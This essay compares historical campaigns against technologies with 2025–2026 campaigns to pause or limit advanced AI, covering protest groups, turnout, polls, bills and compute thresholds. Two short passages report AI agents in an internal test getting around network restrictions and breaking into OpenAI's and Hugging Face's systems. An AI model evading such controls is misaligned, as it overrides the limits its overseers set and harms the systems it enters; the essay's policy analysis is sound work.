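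His ranking, which gives protest more credit for Reagan's change of policy than for the later treaties, is more useful than his numbers. He cites a 1983 conversation in which Reagan told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to see the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Like Dulles's private worries in 1958, this remark is good evidence that public pressure was on a leader's mind.

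Harrison also compared two geoengineering experiments, and sensibly gave protest less credit in the case of SPICE, a British project, than in the Harvard case. The researchers postponed SPICE on 26 September 2011, and an open letter against it appeared later the same day. The letter therefore can't have caused the postponement, although the researchers acted partly because they expected opposition. When they cancelled the project the following April, the lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent.

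He left the American airliner out of his main cases because he thought technical problems and rising costs might have mattered more than protest. He probably underrated protest's role in the 1971 cancellation, given how few votes decided it. He did not estimate the influence of the campaigns for the 1963 test ban, against Concorde or against landmines.

### Technologies that people had reasons to pursue

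Harrison started with protests, whereas the research group AI Impacts started with technologies that were not developed. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from developing a technology but held back because of the harm to others.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the project had investigated by late 2023, with rough estimates of what was at stake. Geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Some countries that restricted nuclear power gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year and 1,000 to 10,000 lives. For Covid-19, the world lost $1 trillion to $10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives by not using challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The list also names genetically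 modified crops, landmines and nuclear weapons as plausible cases that nobody in the project had examined.

Ethics boards could block challenge trials for Covid vaccines without any public protest, because medical experiments need their approval. The boards can expect blame if a volunteer dies but little credit if a vaccine arrives a month sooner. The United States created its boards in 1974, after public anger at abuses such as the Tuskegee study. Public outrage can therefore have an effect for decades if it leads to an institution that refuses by default. Similarly, the 1973 ban on supersonic flight over the United States lasted because it would stay in force until someone acted to repeal it.

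AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* also concludes that scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. For example, climate researchers largely avoided geoengineering until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold.

Restrictions can also make a technology expensive. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them. After that, regulation and public opposition raised costs directly, and companies built fewer plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Blaming high costs alone for stopping nuclear power therefore overlooks how protest helped raise them. Economic explanations for the airliner have the same problem, because its market shrank when the government ruled out flights over land.

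AI Impacts questions its own cases because nobody may have been able to keep most of the value. Cheaper electricity and cleaner air benefit millions of people a little, and no company could charge for a cooler planet. If so, any one actor turned down far less money than the totals suggest. This fits the history of genetically modified crops, where cotton growers defended seed that was already earning them money, but hardly anyone organised in support of Golden Rice.

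The project also selected technologies because people had resisted them. It can therefore show that resistance is possible when a lot of money is at stake, but not how often people resist.

### Reading a pattern into eight cases

With only eight cases, a factor can easily look decisive by chance. Suppose six factors had no effect on the outcomes, and each had a 50 per cent chance of being present in any given case. Each factor would have a 1 in 16 chance of being present in all four victories, which would make it look necessary, and the same chance of being absent from all four defeats, which would make it look sufficient. The chance that at least one of the six would look necessary or sufficient is about 54 per cent.

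The real factors are also correlated. An ally is easier to recruit when there is little to lose by giving way, and a trigger event can broaden a coalition and frighten politicians at the same time. The European campaign had a broad coalition, powerful allies, a veto that worked in its favor and cheap substitutes, so we can't tell from its victory which of these it needed.

The cases are also not independent. The 1963 treaty left the next campaign against testing without fallout as an issue, and European shoppers helped stop genetically modified wheat in the United States.

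A reader of Harrison's essay suggested, and Harrison agreed, that people overlook successful protests because a technology that never arrived seems, in hindsight, doomed from the start. This would make campaigns look less influential than they were. Studying famous victories has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Anyone who fills in a table like this one already knows how each campaign ended, and that knowledge can affect the entries. In December 1969, just after the Senate had backed the airliner, a careful observer would probably have entered "weak" under allies and "high" under cost. Fifteen months later, knowing that Congress had cancelled it, the same observer could easily have found reasons to change both entries.

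## Today's campaigns to pause or limit advanced AI

Nobody yet knows how the campaigns against advanced AI will end. By December 2026 no government had ordered a pause, a temporary halt to developing AI models beyond a stated level. Campaigners had stopped or delayed some data centres, the buildings whose computers train and run the models. Several heads of AI companies had called for slower development, but protests probably did little to persuade them.

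Some campaigners want to limit AI because they fear that companies will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and lose control of it, which could lead to human extinction. Others object to what AI is already doing, or may soon do, to jobs, artists, children and the places where companies build data centres.

### The groups and their demands

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI on Discord in 2023. The group wants a pause on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, backed by a binding international treaty. PauseAI Global has a presence in more than 15 countries. Its leaders think experts have already made a good case to politicians, but politicians still have no reason to act because voters don't ask them to. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

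PauseAI's British branch has a stronger claim to influence than most of these campaigns. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which complained about the company's failure to keep its safety commitments. The company had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first giving access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The letter may have contributed, but other companies already gave the institute early access, so Google might have done the same without it. The early access allowed testing but did not slow development.

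The branch also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety, held in December 2025, and drafted some of the speeches. ControlAI, a group that lobbies lawmakers about extinction risk, led two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Debates and proposed amendments publicly record politicians' positions but do not bind any company.

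Stop AI, based in San Francisco, wants the American government to close OpenAI and every other company trying to build AI that matches human intelligence, and to ban such AI permanently. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, spent about a month on hunger strike outside Anthropic's in September 2025, but neither company stopped developing AI.

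A separate group, Stop the AI Race, asks the head of each major AI company to promise publicly to pause if every other major company credibly does the same. A company could make this promise without giving its rivals an advantage. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined the group's July march because of this demand and would have stayed away from a general protest against AI.

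Pull the Plug began in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders were Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. They want binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear evidence and decide how AI should develop. The group planned to follow its December march with a discussion of the results of what its *Let People Control AI* calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. No British law requires the government to follow an assembly's results.

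Humans in Control is an American group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026. It wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 election, so nobody can judge its success on that goal for another two years. Eventually, it wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

### The coalition to "Freeze AI"

On 20 October 2026 activists held rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that the organiser, Irreplaceable, launched in August, and that its founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions.

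Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the environmental groups Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch, the consumer group Public Citizen, Humans in Control, and Stop the AI Race. The coalition is broad in that nurses, climate activists and people who fear extinction have different interests, but it is narrower politically because most of the partners are on the left.

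Another American alliance is politically much broader but asks for less. In March 2026 the conservative Steve Bannon joined progressives, unions and faith groups in a declaration of 34 principles, including keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Bannon and a union leader can both support such general principles and still disagree about the laws that would put them into practice.

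*Irreplaceable* presents the 1982 nuclear freeze rally in Central Park as its model and credits it with making the United States and the Soviet Union back away from nuclear war, although the rally's organisers never got the freeze they wanted.

### How many people marched

Organisers and reporters have published very different counts for some of the marches. The London figures in the table come from PauseAI (2026), Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026), Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, and Transformer. The San Francisco figures come from KQED, Hunter's *Photos* (2026), and Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

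| Date in 2026 | Place and event | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London, PauseAI and Pull the Plug | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the whole day (Pull the Plug, in Transformer); "thousands" (Extinction Rebellion UK) |
| 11 July | San Francisco, Stop the AI Race | Hundreds (Hunter) |
| 17 September | San Francisco, outside a technology conference | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 20 October | San Francisco, one site of the national walkout | About two dozen (KQED) |
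| 21 November | London, PauseAI | Around 1,000 (Mills); hundreds (Anadolu) |
| 5 December | London, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds (Mills) |

The two lower figures for February are compatible. About 300 people were there at the busiest moment, while Pull the Plug counted everyone who came during the day, including to a discussion after the march. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer who took part claimed "thousands", which is almost certainly wrong. For November, "hundreds" is the safer figure, but on either count the march could be PauseAI's largest so far, as the group said it was.

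The October walkout reached 50 places, but the San Francisco rally was tiny for a city where several leading AI companies have offices. If each place had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been about 1,200, though other rallies may well have been larger.

*One year of PauseAI UK* estimates that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. It calls this figure very rough, and growth from such small numbers may not last. If 1,000 people marched in November 2026 and attendance kept doubling at that rate, it would reach a million in late 2032, after about ten more doublings. The group hopes that an AI disaster short of extinction would bring people out much sooner.

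In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Two people had taken part in the group's first protest, in 2023.

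The warnings worked as a trigger event, but signing up is much easier than marching. If 20,000 people joined in September and 1,000 marched in November, at most one in twenty of the new supporters turned up.

### Extinction, jobs and copyright

People who worry that AI could cause extinction and people who worry about its present harms have often distrusted each other. The first group can seem to treat lost jobs as a distraction, and the second can seem to dismiss extinction as science fiction.

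The London march in February was an attempt to bring them together. PauseAI and Pull the Plug supplied about equal numbers of marchers. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI Global, told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," but said they had all concluded that AI should slow down. Some speakers warned about extinction, while a lecturer who had won a court case against Apple talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, the host asked whether people trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time.

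The marchers could blame the same companies without agreeing on the harm. Their formal demands simply listed both causes. They asked the British government for binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

Agreeing on a law would be harder. An illustrator at the February march had made a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A pause on new models would do little for her, because companies could keep selling images from existing models. A rule requiring payment for copyrighted work would help her, but a company could pay the artists and keep building more powerful systems. A halt to new data centres comes closest to serving both sides, since it would protect the neighbours and limit the computing power available for training.

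PauseAI is wary of taking this alliance too far. Its leaders think a reputation for opposing technology in general could harm the movement, and they avoid associating the group with broad anti-AI feeling. The British branch does talk about lost jobs and autonomous weapons, partly because it considers them "a good stepping stone" to worrying about extinction. Pull the Plug has instead sought a broad alliance. Its December march had climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, according to the group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*.

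Campaigners disagree about whether a narrow demand attracts or repels people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests about future superintelligence, with carefully hedged demands, can attract only a limited number of people. It was written after an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, and it warns that people's anger needs a political outlet. Sloan is a counterexample, but he is only one marcher, and he already followed the subject closely enough to admire the wording of a demand. At the February march, which included many different complaints, Transformer's reporter met people who hadn't been following the week's biggest AI story.

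The groups in the alliance marched separately in the autumn. PauseAI marched in London on 21 November, and Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion marched two weeks later. They may have had practical reasons for this, but each march was smaller than a joint one could have been.

### Local fights over data centres

Opponents of data centres have won more than opponents of frontier AI. Data centre opponents can ask a town council to refuse a building, and their neighbours can see what they are objecting to. Their complaints are usually about water, noise, electricity bills and secrecy.

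In August 2025 the city council of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents fought a project near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. The same month Tucson's council voted unanimously against bringing a large data-centre project into the city, where it would have used the municipal water system. Grassroots pressure clearly had a strong influence on both decisions, since councillors faced crowds of angry residents and little other pressure to refuse.

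The Tucson decision also shows the weakness of a local victory. The developer changed the cooling system so that it would need much less water, but continued with the project outside the city limits.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed American data center projects worth $64 billion between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion over the next three months. Most of the $64 billion was only delayed, and developers may move a blocked project to another county, so these figures overstate how much computing power the campaigns prevented.

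Activists have tried to turn these local fights into a national demand. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, but it has not passed one. Two hundred people marched on Virginia's state capital early in 2026 to protest against data centres there, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. The environmental group Global Action Plan coordinated demonstrations across Britain on the weekend of the February march. In San Francisco in October, protesters outside OpenAI carried signs demanding water for people instead of data centres.

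### What Americans say about AI

Polls suggest that most Americans share some of the campaigners' worries. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were "somewhat or very concerned" that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026).

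Neither result shows that most Americans want a pause. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want better tests, compensation for lost jobs or a slower pace. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very concerned with people who are somewhat concerned, and the second group may not have thought about the subject before the poll.

The polls also do not show how voters rank AI against prices, health care or immigration. The campaigners' plans suggest that it ranks fairly low. Humans in Control is trying to make AI safeguards a meaningful election issue by 2028, which implies that they are not one yet, and Bricmont's request for public support suggests much the same about Europe. Despite widespread concern, marches have so far drawn about a thousand people at most.

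### Employees and company leaders

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and government evaluators inside the companies. The law would let the government block risky training and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still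 opposed a general pause.

These employees and executives are the most powerful allies the campaigners have gained, but there is little sign that the campaigners recruited them. Hundreds of protesters marched to the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July, 17 days before the employees' letter, and asked company heads for public commitments. But the employees and executives had seen the technology for themselves, and had seen it go wrong that month. Anadolu reports that AI agents in an internal test got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

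Evidence that insiders influenced the campaigns is much easier to find than evidence of the reverse. PauseAI UK's membership surged after the insiders' warnings, and Irreplaceable used statements by Amodei, Altman, Hubinger and Coxon to recruit people for its walkout. By November, campaigners no longer had to persuade the public that experts were worried, because the experts had said so themselves.

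Amodei's proposed 90-day wait would only delay a new model, whereas PauseAI wants a halt until developers know how to keep such systems safe. None of the executives' reported statements is the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race asked for.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Pull the Plug also objects to policies based on frameworks that the companies designed, but it wants stricter public control, while Sacks was rejecting a proposal for more regulation. Amodei's support could therefore make a law less appealing to people who distrust the industry, whether they favor or oppose more regulation.

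### Bills in Congress and a lawsuit

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill that most resembles the campaigners' demands, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Sanders said it was irresponsible for society to let AI companies make their products even more advanced.

Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI without ordering a general pause. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

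| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

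None of these is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. The act's power to limit the growth of capabilities comes closest to what the campaigners want.

It is hard to say how much the protests contributed to the bills. Irreplaceable wanted federal legislation, and its partners could show sympathetic members of Congress that organised voters cared. But the bills also followed the employees' letter, the executives' appeals and several alarming incidents, any of which could have persuaded politicians to act. The campaign probably made the Sanders–Casar bill a little more likely and had less effect on the others, which are closer to Amodei's proposals than to a freeze.

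The lawsuit of 12 November is easier to trace to campaigners, because they brought it. Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). A judge could in principle order a halt that Congress has refused to consider, but so far the plaintiffs have only filed the case.

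### Money on both sides

Most groups that organise marches have very little money. PauseAI Global spent less than $600,000 in its first three years and had funds only until October 2026. Its British branch costs about £100,000 a year. The branch's funding was due to run out in mid-2026, and an appeal had raised about £5,000 from individuals. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, has a yearly budget of about $440,000, judging by *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*.

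The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns against autonomous weapons, can spend much more. In February 2026 it launched a drive for AI regulation, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and it could spend up to $8 million on the effort, according to Hardin's *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (2026).

Opponents of strict regulation have far more money. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on elections, more than 160 times what PauseAI Global had spent in three years. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. But the industry is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

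## Which deciding factors carry over to AI

In 2023, when the first public protests against advanced AI were only months old, Charlie Harrison asked whether they could bring about a pause in the United States within about five years. He had also estimated the influence of protests against other technologies, but he relied mainly on the history of genetically modified crops in Europe. He spent 70 to 80 hours studying that history and another ten on what it implied for AI. He concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run.

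### Harrison's forecast, three years on

Harrison's first reason for hope was that the public already worried about AI. In surveys from 2023, about 45 per cent of Americans thought AI could cause human extinction, and more than half supported pausing some kinds of AI development. About two-thirds of Americans now think AI is developing too fast, so the worry has lasted. But in 2023 fewer than one American in 200 named AI as the most important political issue. Harrison replied that just as few named Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. The comparison is weak, because politicians know pensioners will punish anyone who cuts Medicare, while no politician has yet lost a seat for letting AI develop too quickly.

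Harrison also thought small protests could work, as they had against genetically modified crops, because reporters covered them so heavily. He was right that marches still attract reporters, but PauseAI's British branch gained tens of thousands of supporters in September 2026 because insiders had warned about extinction. Harrison had suggested that safety researchers might set off a wave of public concern by going on strike, and one researcher's resignation came close to that.

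He considered the lack of political allies the main obstacle, because he could not find a policymaker who clearly supported a pause. A bill in Congress would now impose one, and the heads of several AI companies want slower development. But Congress has not passed the bill and the executives do not want a pause, so the obstacle remains.

Harrison's judgement of the AI industry's lobby is now his most outdated. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and he doubted that AI companies were spending at that rate, though he warned that this could change quickly. Leading the Future, the industry-backed group of political committees, later started with more than $100 million for elections alone. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that its aims included blocking state rules on AI and punishing the lawmakers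 who promoted them. Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favours safeguards, together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written a state AI bill and who lost (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

The industry's money seems to have achieved less in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI groups backed went on to lose. They may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, but their defeats still give other politicians less reason to fear the industry.

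### Allies who want different rules

The airliner's opponents complained about noise, wasted taxes and damage to the atmosphere, but a single vote against the funding satisfied all of them. No single measure would satisfy all opponents of AI, because a pause and a copyright law would each satisfy only some of them.

Harrison recommended an alliance with artists anyway. He reasoned that training might become much harder if courts forced companies to remove artists' work from their training data. He was more doubtful about other groups. A halt to frontier AI would leave facial recognition and similar narrow systems in use. He thought campaigners against biased algorithms might gain from a pause, but they did not call for one and distrusted warnings about extinction.

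Coalitions helped most in the past when they won over people from the other side. Something like this has happened in the AI industry, where Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of safeguards and OpenAI's president has helped fund opposing ones. But unlike the European supermarkets, which stopped selling genetically modified ingredients, every AI company that supports regulation is still building more capable models. The split therefore makes regulation more likely but does little to bring about a pause.

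### A harm that the rule would remove

Opponents of nuclear tests could point to strontium in milk and promise that a ban would stop tests from adding more. Few complaints about AI combine a harm that people can point to with a demand that would prevent more of it. Data centres come closest, because neighbours can hear the noise and a council can prevent it by refusing permission to build. People who lose work to AI are identifiable too, but a pause on new models would leave existing models available to replace them. A pause is aimed directly at the danger of extinction, but campaigners can't point to anyone that danger has already harmed.

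In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident is the closest thing to a present harm from frontier AI, and limits on capable models might have prevented it. But the victims were technology companies, and a break-in at a technology company is unlikely to alarm parents the way contaminated milk did.

Harrison advised campaigners to talk less about risk and more about injustice. He thought slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" gave people nobody to be angry with. He wanted protesters to name the companies responsible instead of blaming an "arms race". He drew on William Gamson, who held that people do not act on abstract arguments about future effects, even when they accept them.

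Some of the people most worried about extinction object that anger would distort the argument. One reader told Harrison that politicians need to understand the technical danger, and that rewarding them for calming the public would produce the wrong rules. On this view, loud activists would also make claims that officials knew to be false, letting companies present themselves as the side with science behind it. Other critics point out that emotional campaigns led environmentalists to oppose nuclear power, a source of low-carbon electricity.

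The history of nuclear testing partly supports the objectors. The 1963 treaty addressed the harm campaigners had made vivid but allowed testing to continue underground. In the same way, a movement that recruits people mainly through anger about copyright could end up with a copyright settlement.

But campaigners can appeal to injustice without exaggerating. Leaders of AI companies have said that their products could threaten humanity, yet they keep building them without asking the people they may endanger. This accusation is accurate, has a specific culprit, and concerns the same danger that a pause is meant to prevent.

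### When developers ask for limits

An AI company can slow its own work without anyone's permission, but it cannot slow its rivals. Anthropic has delayed a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not share the campaigners' aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

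A company may ask for limits because it fears its own technology, wants to bind its competitors, or expects rules to reassure customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. His suspicion has a precedent in Monsanto, which asked for rules on genetically modified crops to reassure the public and later got a policy that let companies decide what to test.

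One of Anthropic's proposals fits poorly with the theory that the company is trying to escape supervision. Since June 2026 it has wanted rules for large developers to cover models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power it had earlier suggested as a threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). The proposal does not prove that Anthropic is disinterested, since a rich company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small one.

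Developers might also influence each other without a law, as British supermarkets did after the supermarket chain Iceland removed genetically modified ingredients. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. This may well spread inexpensive practices, such as extra tests. It is less likely to spread restraint, because an AI company that stops improving its models may lose its customers, whereas a supermarket could switch to unmodified soya and keep selling the same meals.

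### Sunk investment and a billion users

Campaigners against AI are late by one measure and early by another. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You. That is about 90 times its average quarterly spending in 2023. More than a billion people use AI products, and many would resist losing them, as Indian cotton growers resisted losing their seed.

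However, a pause on future models would leave people with the ones they already use, as Harrison pointed out. Nobody depends yet on a model that hasn't been trained, so its future users are unlikely to organise to defend it, just as hardly anyone who stood to benefit from Golden Rice organised to defend that. A pause would first hurt the companies and investors who have paid for computers expecting better models, and they are well organised.

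Campaigners against AI also lack the scheduled government decisions that helped opponents of the airliner and of modified crops in Europe. An American company can train and release a model without a vote or official approval, so the technology advances while Congress debates.

### Rival states and downloadable models

Military and economic rivalry is the biggest difference between AI and airliners or genetically modified crops. If the United States stopped developing AI and China did not, America could lose its lead in a technology with obvious military uses. European governments took no comparable risk when they refused genetically modified maize.

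The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the 1963 test ban despite their rivalry, and it applied to both equally. Eisenhower had found the 1958 halt in testing easier to accept because the United States was expected to lead in weapons. Supporters of an AI pause can similarly argue that a pause is easier for the United States to accept while American companies lead. Amodei wants to keep that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China, while also pursuing a safety agreement with China. These policies may undermine each other, because China has less reason to accept a limit that keeps it behind the United States.

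Substitutes helped campaigners against modified crops, because a supermarket could buy ordinary soya instead, but they hinder campaigners against AI. A business that cannot buy a restricted American model can download a foreign one that no American regulator has examined. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. The best of these models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American ones.

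Governments also cannot recall copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. India failed to keep illegal genetically modified cotton out of its fields, and copying a file is easier than smuggling seed. Open weights therefore limit what a pause could achieve, though it could still stop companies from training and publishing stronger models.

### Checking a limit on training

Fallout let countries detect each other's atmospheric nuclear tests from abroad. Training an AI model produces no such evidence, and it runs on the same kind of computers used to answer customers' questions.

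Most proposals for limits therefore count the arithmetic operations used in training. A common threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching the threshold takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. Few organisations have that many chips, so inspectors could in principle watch all of those organisations.

In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that were the most capable of their time (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). According to IT之家, McCandlish added that relying on the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic's preferred threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would cover more models, but inspectors would have to look for groups of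 about 2,900 chips, which far more organisations can assemble.

The lower threshold would not stay adequate for long either. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 10<sup>25</sup> after two years and less than 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold or permit models they had meant to prevent.

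The disclosure alarmed some people who favour an international agreement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for plans that depend on monitoring large groups of computers. One such plan would publish every improvement in training methods, on the assumption that anyone able to use it would be monitored. One reply pointed out that a statement about "most" models allows for the strongest ones to have used more computation. Its writer guessed that one of them had needed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in which case even methods three times as efficient would need 10<sup>26</sup> to match it. Another reply concluded more modestly that secret projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

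OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits on pretraining loss instead of computing power. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

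Models with similar losses can differ greatly in capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, so their figures are only roughly comparable. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan thinks this could create new safety risks.

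Anthropic would instead have independent evaluators judge what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models AI does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also proposes tracking how it divides its computers between uses. These measures are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but they require giving outsiders access to a company's systems. American companies might accept that, but rival governments might not. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban treaty got past a similar dispute only by leaving out underground tests. Nobody has yet found a part of AI development that is both dangerous enough to be worth banning and visible from abroad.

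### A moratorium, a licence and a pause

How well the past cases apply to AI depends on what a campaign demands. The table uses the same questions to compare a local moratorium on data centres, an American law requiring a licence before a company releases an advanced model, and an international pause on training.

| Question | Local moratorium | National licensing law | International pause |
|---|---|---|---|
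| What harm would it remove? | Noise and demand for water and power nearby | The release of models that regulators consider dangerous | Risks from models beyond the limit |
| Who has to agree? | A council, or local voters | Congress and usually the president | At least the American and Chinese governments |
| What would they lose? | Tax revenue and construction work | Industry support and perhaps some speed | Perhaps a military and economic lead |
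| Whom does delay help? | The campaigners, once the pause begins | The companies until the law passes, then the campaigners | The companies |
| How could developers get round it? | By building elsewhere | By using unreleased models themselves | By training in secret |
| Who could check? | Anyone who passes the site | Inspectors inside companies | Inspectors inside rival countries |
| Closest past case | Bans on supersonic flight over land | European approval of modified crops | A ban on underground nuclear tests |

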